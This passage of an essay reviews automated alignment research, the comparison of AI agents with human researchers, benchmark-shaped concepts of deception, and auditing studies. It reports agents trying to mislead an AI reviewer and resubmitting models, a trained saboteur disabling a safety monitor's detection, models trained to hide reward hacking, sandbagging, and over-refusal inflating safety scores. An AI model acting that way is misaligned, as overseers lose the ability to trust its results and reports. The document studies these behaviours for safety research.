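4. The agent trains a small open model for about half an hour on one GPU.
5. A separate program scores the trained model and the agent posts the result for the others.

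The score on each benchmark is the share of the gap to perfection that the method closes:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 80 per cent of the gap on each of two benchmarks and 10 per cent on a third, the ordinary average is 57 per cent, but the geometric mean is 40 per cent, because ∛(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.4. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero. This scoring pushes the agents towards fixes that work on every benchmark.

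The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions. This check was fairly loose, because it would only catch drops in instruction-following scores larger than about 11 to 13 points. Those scores fell in all ten main results, by about 10 to 12 points in five of them.

### Held-out tests and audits

For every failure, the agents' top-ranked method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. The methods the researchers picked for further testing kept their advantage on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In Petri audits, in which one AI model invents a scenario and another grades the conversation, the selected methods made models safer for almost every failure, whether the audit lasted one, three or five turns. These results would be hard to explain if the agents had only learned the peculiarities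 of a few tests.

But the held-out tests kept the original definitions. Chen and colleagues required each test to probe the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents worked on. For example, they treat lying under pressure and lying on instruction as two mechanisms, and don't expect a fix for one to fix the other. The Petri auditor likewise had instructions to look for the behaviour the benchmarks measure. This makes sense for testing whether a fix works on new cases of the same kind, but it can't show whether the definitions left out something important.

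Deception scores also improved much less in the audits than on the benchmarks. Petri's judge scored the worst moment of each conversation from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. The untrained model averaged 7.5 and the selected method 5.7, which is a little over a quarter of the way to a perfect 1, compared with 82 per cent on the benchmarks. The two scales aren't equivalent, and judging by the worst moment is strict. But a method from the middle of the ranking did just as well in the audit, at 5.4, so moving from the middle to the top of the ranking apparently brought no improvement that the audit could detect. The results for prompt injection were more encouraging. The average score fell from 8.7 to 2.1, though most of that gain also came in the lower half of the ranking.

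Using several benchmarks mattered a great deal. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 71 per cent of the gap there but only 2 per cent on a second benchmark, and it made the model worse on a third. The researchers repeated this with three teams of agents, each working on a different jailbreak benchmark. Each team improved its score on its own benchmark, but almost none of the improvement carried over to the others.

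The jailbreak teams also found that refusing more often raises a safety score. On one benchmark, methods that made models refuse too many harmless requests closed 80 per cent of the gap, while acceptable methods closed 29 per cent. The researchers had expected this and rejected the over-cautious methods automatically. In a longer run, twelve agents spent a week reducing ten failures at once in a larger model, and 69 of the 73 rejected submissions failed because of excessive refusals. Without that rule, the agents' results would have counted refusing harmless requests as safety, even if the researchers meant something else by the word.

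Claude Sonnet 5 then tried to fix an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, that had not been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. In 60 hours, Sonnet 5 closed 65 per cent of the gap, compared with 72 per cent for the released model. This seems closer to real alignment work than training small models. But this time Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score itself, so the audit was no longer an independent check, and the researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

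### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for the same benchmarks. They had worked in the field for two and a half years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They could spend up to eight hours on an idea and produced 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to surpass it.

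The people could not test and revise their ideas, while an agent could see which benchmark was lagging and work on it. This was a severe handicap for the people because a single unimproved benchmark reduces the score to zero. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck probably inflated it somewhat.

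The most striking figures in Anthropic's summary are for deception, where the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and people closed 20 per cent. These figures compare the agents' best methods, averaged over several runs, with the average human proposal. According to the same summary, Claude's best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues see the contest as support for a division of labour rather than as a direct comparison. People would choose or build the benchmarks, agents would find promising methods and people would then refine them.

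They also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. In 30 runs, the agents began by faithfully implementing one person's idea and could then change or abandon it. These runs ended with about the same scores as 30 runs in which agents chose their own direction. Both groups had first read a survey of published research, nearly all of it by people, so the result doesn't mean that people's ideas were useless to the agents.

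### Convergence on familiar methods

For each failure, the agents mostly settled on one approach, usually the one most common in the literature. For sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. For power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The favourite approach differed from one failure to another.

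Chen and colleagues measured variety by having Claude sort the methods into families and calculating the Shannon entropy of recent proposals:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the families' shares. If every recent method belongs to one family, H is 0 bits. If eight families are equally common, it is 3 bits. In an experiment on jailbreaks, giving five agents five different human ideas raised the starting figure to 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 when all five began with the same idea. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, the figure was about 0.4 bits with or without human ideas, which is roughly what one gets if ten of the last eleven methods belong to the same family.

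This convergence may have several causes, not all of them limitations of Claude. The agents shared a survey and a leaderboard, which the researchers provided so that agents would build on one another's work. The scoring also favoured methods that already worked. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the agents switched to preference optimisation once it did better, so they weren't blindly following the literature. Grouping methods into broad families can also hide useful differences between them. In the sycophancy run, about three-quarters of the methods used activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity as it writes, typically to produce better examples for the model to learn from.

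Variety didn't reliably help either. The April agents did much better with different starting directions, but the August agents did not, possibly because the April directions were deliberately vague, while the August ones were complete proposals that the agents had to implement first. The August agents also began with a literature survey. Across the ten failures, variety fell slightly during the runs while scores kept rising.

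A rising score does little to justify convergence if the score is misleading. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) describes "algorithmic mode collapse", in which research agents use fewer and fewer kinds of changes because those changes reliably move the metric, sometimes without improving the underlying system. The held-out tests make this unlikely to explain the August results as a whole, but it could explain why the final score gains on deception didn't improve the audit results.

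The researchers got more unusual methods when they asked for them. In two extra runs, an agent could train a model only if an AI judge rated its proposal surprising enough. The winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy, and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas had scored 36 and 41, slightly below the agents' original scores. The benchmark scores were as good as before or better. In the Petri audits, the novel method was much safer on power seeking, but on sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary method and barely better than the untrained model. The novelty scores also came from AI judges, which had overrated the novelty of AI ideas in Bao and colleagues' study of scientific hypotheses.

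### The same idea of deception

The researchers fixed the ten definitions before the agents started, and the agents couldn't change them, so these results don't measure concepts. The number of different methods the agents tried doesn't show how broad the idea of deception they were given was, because they could have tried a hundred methods against a narrow one. Nobody checked whether the people who ran these experiments, or who read about them, now count fewer things as deception.

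Chen and colleagues reprint in full the best human proposal for reducing deception and the best agent proposal, and the two show how a benchmark can shape a researcher's account of a problem. Both start from the observation that the small model answers a neutral question correctly but contradicts itself under pressure, and both train it to keep its neutral answer when pressured. The human researcher reasons that the model must fail because it is sensitive to context, not because it lacks knowledge, since the score is defined against the model's own stated belief. The agent aims for "pressure-invariant honesty" and trains the model on pairs of prompts that differ only in whether a statement in them is true, so that the model learns to correct the false statement and accept the true one.

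MASK compares answers in two settings, and both proposals attribute deception to a difference between such answers, so a feature of the tool reappears in the theory. But the person and the agent had the same briefing and were trying to improve the same score, so a theory of deception by omission would have been surprising from either. Since the person's proposal also resembles the benchmark, the resemblance is evidence of the benchmark's influence and not of anything peculiar to AI.

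The human researcher considered how the score might mislead and included a check on vague answers, because "a model that stops expressing beliefs would look safer while being less honest". The agent's safeguards are mainly meant to stop the model from ignoring legitimate instructions, which the experiment also scored. One pair of proposals is far too little evidence to establish a difference between people and agents, but someone could look for one in the other 29 human ideas and the agents' 1,601 short papers.

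The agents could not address failures that had no benchmark. Chen and colleagues write that agents then have "nothing to hill-climb against", and they mention failures too new or too rare for anyone to have built a test. One remedy they suggest is a system that automatically generates an evaluation from a few examples of a new failure. This would give AI a much larger part in defining the failure, because the system would have to decide which features of the examples matter.

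The choice of problems is the clearest sign here that people favour questions AI can handle. Anthropic says it deliberately picked a problem unusually well suited to automation for the April experiment, and the August team gave existing benchmarks as a reason for its choice. But anyone demonstrating a new tool will start with a task that suits it, so these choices don't show that alignment researchers as a whole are neglecting other problems.

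### Errors that pass review

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute consider what could go wrong when agents take on less tidy problems. They assume the agents aren't trying to sabotage anything, but worry that automated research could still lead people to conclude, from evidence that looks sound, that a dangerous system is safe.

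Research tasks can be "crisp", meaning experts can agree on whether an answer is right, or "fuzzy", meaning they can't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, anyone can see whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Fuzzy tasks are dangerous when people's judgment is systematically wrong. One example is deciding how well a good result on an honesty test predicts a powerful system's behaviour in situations that nobody can safely test.

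People make mistakes on such tasks too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect agents' mistakes to be harder to catch. One reason is that developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. If an agent tends to make 100 kinds of error and reviewers can recognise 90 of them, training against the reviewers' complaints may remove those 90 and leave the ten that nobody notices, so the work would look flawless to the reviewers. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, a human researcher is unlikely to name a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it, but an agent might.

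The August study contains a crude version of this problem. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model for another chance at a higher score, but in eight it tried to mislead the AI reviewer. One agent planned to imitate a sycophancy test in its training data and reasoned that "I can defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the attempts to trick the reviewer reached the top three on a leaderboard. The researchers caught the cheating because the agents wrote down what they were doing, so the count can't include any cheating that left no trace.

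Another problem arises when people combine results that share an assumption. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that an agent writes ten papers, each with some evidence that the next AI system isn't scheming. The papers may all rely on the persona selection model, a theory of how language models behave. Suppose a reader initially thinks scheming is as likely as not, and each paper's evidence is twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, or about a thousand to one. But suppose the reader still sees a 20 per cent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the papers are no evidence at all. Then, even if every paper's calculations are correct, the chance of scheming is at least 10 per cent (half of 20), about a hundred times as high.

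A shared concept, such as a definition of deception that covers only false statements, can have the same effect as a shared theory. Human researchers share concepts too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect the problem to be worse with agents, which have the same training and can produce many more papers than anyone has time to read closely.

They also expect agents to propose their own measures of alignment eventually. People devised PGR, and the April agents only tried to raise it. If an agent's measure had a flaw that reviewers missed, all later research that used it would inherit the flaw. Other sciences correct such mistakes when later experiments fail. Physicists gave up the ether, the medium thought to carry light waves, after experiments such as Michelson and Morley's in 1887. In alignment, researchers might not discover the mistake until a dangerous system had been released.

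Bowkis and colleagues argue this but didn't run an experiment to test it. Chen and colleagues reply that their own setting is comparatively safe because people specified the tests in advance. That is a fair answer for the ten failures they studied, but it doesn't settle the fuzzy questions of whether those are the right ten tests and how far the results apply to other systems.

### Why automation may still help

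*Alignment is not solved*, a blog post on automated alignment research, admits that the team behind it made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks despite working on them for much of 2025. It argues that automated alignment research may be possible without solving those tasks first. Carlsmith makes a similar case in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He is most hopeful about research that people can check by experiment or formal proof. He thinks agents could do a huge amount of it, and that the results would then help people safely automate the more conceptual work. Deciding what should count as deception is conceptual work, so under his plan people would have to keep doing it for some time.

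The August results give this view some support. The agents' methods worked on tests the agents had never seen, and audits mostly confirmed the results. A model that lies less under pressure is an improvement even if it still misleads people by omission, as long as nobody concludes that it has stopped deceiving them. People also wrote every definition, chose every benchmark and added the rule against excessive refusals, so they could have widened a definition at any point.

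Agents could make that cheaper. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, not counting the cost of training models, while they paid their human researchers $150. At that price, a team could have agents develop fixes against several definitions of deception, including one that covers misleading omissions, and see whether a fix for deception under one definition reduced or increased it under the others. Someone would first have to decide which omissions count as deceptive and build a good test for them.

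## Testing research tools on systems whose workings are known

Anyone who builds a test for misleading omissions needs to check whether it detects them or mostly reflects its designer's assumptions. The most direct check is to try the tool on a system that researchers already understand. Heap and colleagues did this when they ran autoencoders on random networks, which had learned nothing. In a well-known case from neuroscience, researchers tried their tools on a system for which they had the complete wiring diagram.

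### Neuroscience on a video game chip

The MOS 6502 was the processor in the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran Atari's games console. A team called Visual6502 photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors, the switches that do the computing. Their map was accurate enough to simulate the chip running games. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) studied the simulation as if it were an animal's brain. They treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours, and ran each for ten seconds from startup.

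The researchers knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like, because computer science students learn it. The processor fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and switches on the parts that carry it out, such as an adder that sums the numbers in two small stores called registers. The adder is made of logic gates, each of which is made of a few transistors.

Neuroscientists often study a part of the brain by seeing what an animal can't do without it. Jonas and Kording disabled each transistor in the chip in turn and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, while disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. A further 186 were each needed for only one game, so a researcher could call some of them "Donkey Kong transistors". But these transistors do simple jobs such as helping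 to add two digits, and no part of the chip is specialised for Donkey Kong. The category came from the experimenters' choice to test which of the three games each transistor was needed for.

Jonas and Kording also measured tuning, which for a neuron means how its firing rate changes with some feature of what the animal sees. A few transistors switched on much more often at particular levels of screen brightness. They looked closely at five of these transistors and knew from the wiring that none was directly involved in setting the brightness. The pattern probably reflected different stages of the game.

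The results on connections were more mixed. One method tests whether past activity in one region helps predict activity in another. It correctly showed that the registers affect the accumulator, which holds results, but in Pitfall it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers. Another method sorted transistors into types by their connections, as neuroscientists do with cells. Jonas and Kording had presented this result as a success in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* (2014), because the types matched groups that chip designers recognise, such as transistors that store data. Three years later they called it "superficially impressive", since the chip has only one physical type of transistor and the groups don't explain how it computes. Both judgments are reasonable, because even researchers who know the answer have to decide how much of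 it a tool should be able to recover.

Activity averaged over areas of the chip even showed rhythms like those in brain recordings, although the rhythms were a by-product of the computation. Each method produced the kind of result it produces in brains, and a neuroscientist without the wiring diagram would have had little reason to doubt the results.

### Whether the chip was a fair test

The neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading" in the Science News article *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*. Brains can often compensate for damage, their connections change as they learn, and they have no separate software. He doesn't think methods for understanding one system should have to work on the other.

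Jonas and Kording reply that the chip ought to be easier to understand than a brain, because it has far fewer parts, behaves the same way every time, and lets an experimenter change anything. This is a good answer to the complaint that brains are more complicated, but not a full answer to the complaint that they are organised differently. Jonas and Kording themselves say that tuning may be more informative in brains, where areas seem to be more specialised. Their experiment shows that strong tuning isn't enough to establish what a part is for, but given this possible difference, it doesn't show that any particular finding about the brain is wrong.

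A second objection is that they chose poor experiments. In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster suggests setting the voltage on a single transistor and measuring the output, then doing the same with a handful of transistors to discover the logic gates, and then with a circuit such as an adder. Someone could work up to the textbook explanation this way. The suggestion is realistic because neuroscientists already stimulate small groups of neurons, but Benster admits that nobody knows what the brain's modules are or whether it has a similar hierarchy.

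Jonas and Kording largely agree about the experiments. They would have learned more from disabling transistors if they could have made the chip repeat one operation, and they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them. But searching for adders requires having the right concept in advance, which a researcher studying an unfamiliar system lacks.

### Planting a hidden objective

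Nobody has a full description of a language model's goals, but researchers can train a goal into a model and test whether other people can find it. Marks and colleagues did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. They trained the model to pursue a form of reward hacking and to keep this secret. Anthropic describes dozens of odd behaviours that resulted, such as putting chocolate into every recipe and asking for tips. Auditors had to find the motive that connected them. Four teams tried without knowing the answer, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three succeeded.

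Anthropic later gave the same game to an AI agent that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that the agent won 13 per cent of the time under realistic conditions. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. The researchers had used this game while developing the agent, which may have improved its results.

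Searching the training data was important for winning, but outside auditors may not have that data. Anthropic's researchers reported on the Transformer Circuits Thread that agents could win without the data by reading a model's activations with natural language autoencoders. In *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach (2026) puts these agents' success rate at 12 to 15 per cent, four to five times that of the alternatives.

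People did better than single agents on this game, though four teams are too few for a precise comparison. The agents also had trouble keeping track of a long investigation, which is generally not a problem for people. A tool that helps an AI auditor may therefore be less useful to a person, and vice versa.

### How tools changed what auditors looked for

A test on one model with one secret is narrow. Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, including flattery, a secret loyalty to Russia's interests and growing more excited as a conversation goes on. They planted each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess, producing 56 models in total.

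The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model. It could always chat with the target, and in most runs it had one additional tool. At the end it made ten guesses, and an AI judge decided whether any of them was right. Three of the tools got the target to produce unusual kinds of text: continuing a document, writing the user's next message, or completing an answer that the investigator had started. They helped only when a second model wrote many varied prompts for them:

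| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing a document, with a second model's prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, with a second model's prompts | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer, with a second model's prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three without a second model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Pushing the target's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

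Petri's standard scenarios are largely about high-stakes sabotage. Investigators that read its summaries asked the target only about a third as many questions of their own as investigators that didn't. Half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, which investigators without the summaries almost never considered. Reading the summaries shifted investigators' attention towards some behaviours and away from others. They found the tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 without Petri, but found a strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60.

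Pushing activations towards honesty was worse, because it made targets admit to faults they didn't have, and the investigators pursued these false leads. Someone using this tool on an ordinary model could easily take such a confession as evidence of a hidden goal. Here the researchers knew the confessions were false because they had planted something else.

Even good evidence didn't always help the AI auditors. Petri's summaries accurately described the model that became more and more excited, but the auditors mistook this unfamiliar behaviour for sycophancy, a fault they already had a concept for.

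### What a person found that the AI auditor missed

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, January 2026) describes a blind test of Anthropic's own auditing process. The researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work and mixed them with two harmless ones. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one saboteur made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. An AI auditor held about 2,100 conversations with each model, graded them and wrote a report. Sam Bowman, who does this auditing for real Claude releases, then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

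Bowman classified all five models correctly by reading the highest-scoring conversations, including those the AI auditor had marked as bizarre. The auditor's report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, even though the auditor almost always recognised the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations. The evidence was lost when the auditor combined its results across conversations. If 20 of 2,100 conversations score 10 for sabotage and the rest average 2, the overall average is only 2.08. The harmless models misbehaved often enough to hide such a small difference.

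The person and the AI system therefore agreed on what counted as sabotage. The error came from the averaging, and a researcher who looked only at the scores would have cleared two saboteurs. The auditor would have done better against released models, which misbehave less. But the saboteurs weren't trained to hide, which made the test easier.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which studied models that deliberately underperform, also concluded that people were still the best detectors, but it used only one team of auditors and ten models. Stronger models have come out since all these studies, so the AI auditors' success rates are probably out of date.

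### The limits of a planted answer

A planted behaviour may be unusually easy to find. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared 33 specially trained models with the originals. The researchers ran both versions on unrelated web text and subtracted the original's activations from the trained model's. The difference often revealed what the extra training was about. When they amplified this difference in a model trained to love cats and asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the response included a "cozy cat coffee". AI agents given this information were more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models. Mixing ordinary text into the training removed most of the trace, but sometimes weakened the planted behaviour. A tool that detects such traces might miss a bad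 goal that a model had picked up gradually during ordinary training.

The way researchers plant a behaviour also affects which tools appear effective. In Sheshadri and colleagues' experiment, getting the target to continue a document worked best on models that had learned their behaviour from documents, where it succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two percentage points.

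The designers' choice of behaviours also limits what these tests can show. An auditor wins by naming what the designers planted, so it loses if it instead finds a real fault in the original Llama model. If designers think of deception as making false statements, they will plant false statements, and a tool that can't detect omissions will pass. They could fix this by planting omissions. The model that cares about animals comes close, since it withholds information from users who might harm animals, but an auditor could identify its concern for animals without noticing the omissions.

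### Using tools with different assumptions

Researchers often have no planted answer to test a tool against, and published findings are a poor substitute. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.1 work out what small parts of language models called attention heads do, then compared its explanations with those of human experts. Claude seemed to do well, but for one famous circuit it could list the heads and their functions from memory. Its performance dropped when the researchers scrambled most of the experimental evidence, so it was partly relying on that evidence, but its agreement with the experts was clearly an inflated measure of what it had discovered.

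The experts weren't always right either. They had labelled one head as attending to the previous word, but a wider check showed that it attended most strongly to that word in only 42 per cent of cases.

Haklay and colleagues therefore tried a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's description. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their internal weights should barely change the model's predictions. The size of the change gives a distance between heads, and for each head one can calculate

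s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is its average distance from the other heads in its group and b is its average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means that the head clearly belongs where the experts put it, and a negative score means that it behaves more like the heads in another group. The experts' groupings averaged between 0.02 and 0.21 on five tasks, while random groupings averaged between −0.18 and −0.28. The experts' labels thus received some support from a method that could have contradicted them, although the groups were far from distinct. On one task, the best AI grouping scored 0.30 and the experts' scored 0.16.

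Checking one method against another avoids circular confirmation only for assumptions that the two methods don't share. Expert labels and weight swaps both treat the attention head as the natural unit, so both could miss a function that a model spreads thinly over many heads. Disagreement also needs careful interpretation. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that interpretability methods with different assumptions give different kinds of explanation, so two tools may disagree because they are being used to answer different questions.

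### Deciding in advance what would count against a concept

Researchers can nearly always explain away an awkward result after they have seen it. Writing down beforehand which result would count against them makes this harder. Bronder (2026) did this in *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, a study of how a test's design affects a model's apparent honesty.

The model played a text adventure and eventually had to say how its quest had ended. Whenever it really completed the quest, the game stopped at once and recorded a win, so any claim of completion was false and no AI judge had to decide. In the first version, the model could report only that the quest was complete or that it was unreachable. Bronder then added "incomplete" and repeated the same four scenarios ten times each:

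| Outcome | Two possible verdicts | Three possible verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| "Complete" (always false) | 22 | 7 |
| "Unreachable" | 16 | 0 |
| "Incomplete" | Not available | 28 |
| Ran out of moves | 2 | 5 |

The model looked much less honest when the test gave it no way to report that it hadn't finished. But "incomplete" could never be a wrong answer, so the lower figure doesn't prove that the model had become better at judging its own progress.

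Bronder had also predicted that the narrator's style, from heroic saga to work log, would change the model's verdicts in a definite order. The plan stated that finding no such order would be a publishable result. No order appeared, and Bronder reported that the prediction had failed. However, the model declared the quest complete or unreachable about twice as often with any distinctive style as with a plain narrator. Bronder treated this only as a hypothesis for a later experiment, because nobody had predicted it and the prompts differed in other ways.

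This was one author's study of one model in one game, and the failed prediction was about the test rather than about what honesty is. But a team could apply the same method to a concept. Before collecting data, it could commit in writing to stop using MASK scores as a measure of honesty in general if high-scoring models mislead people with true statements as often as low-scoring ones do.
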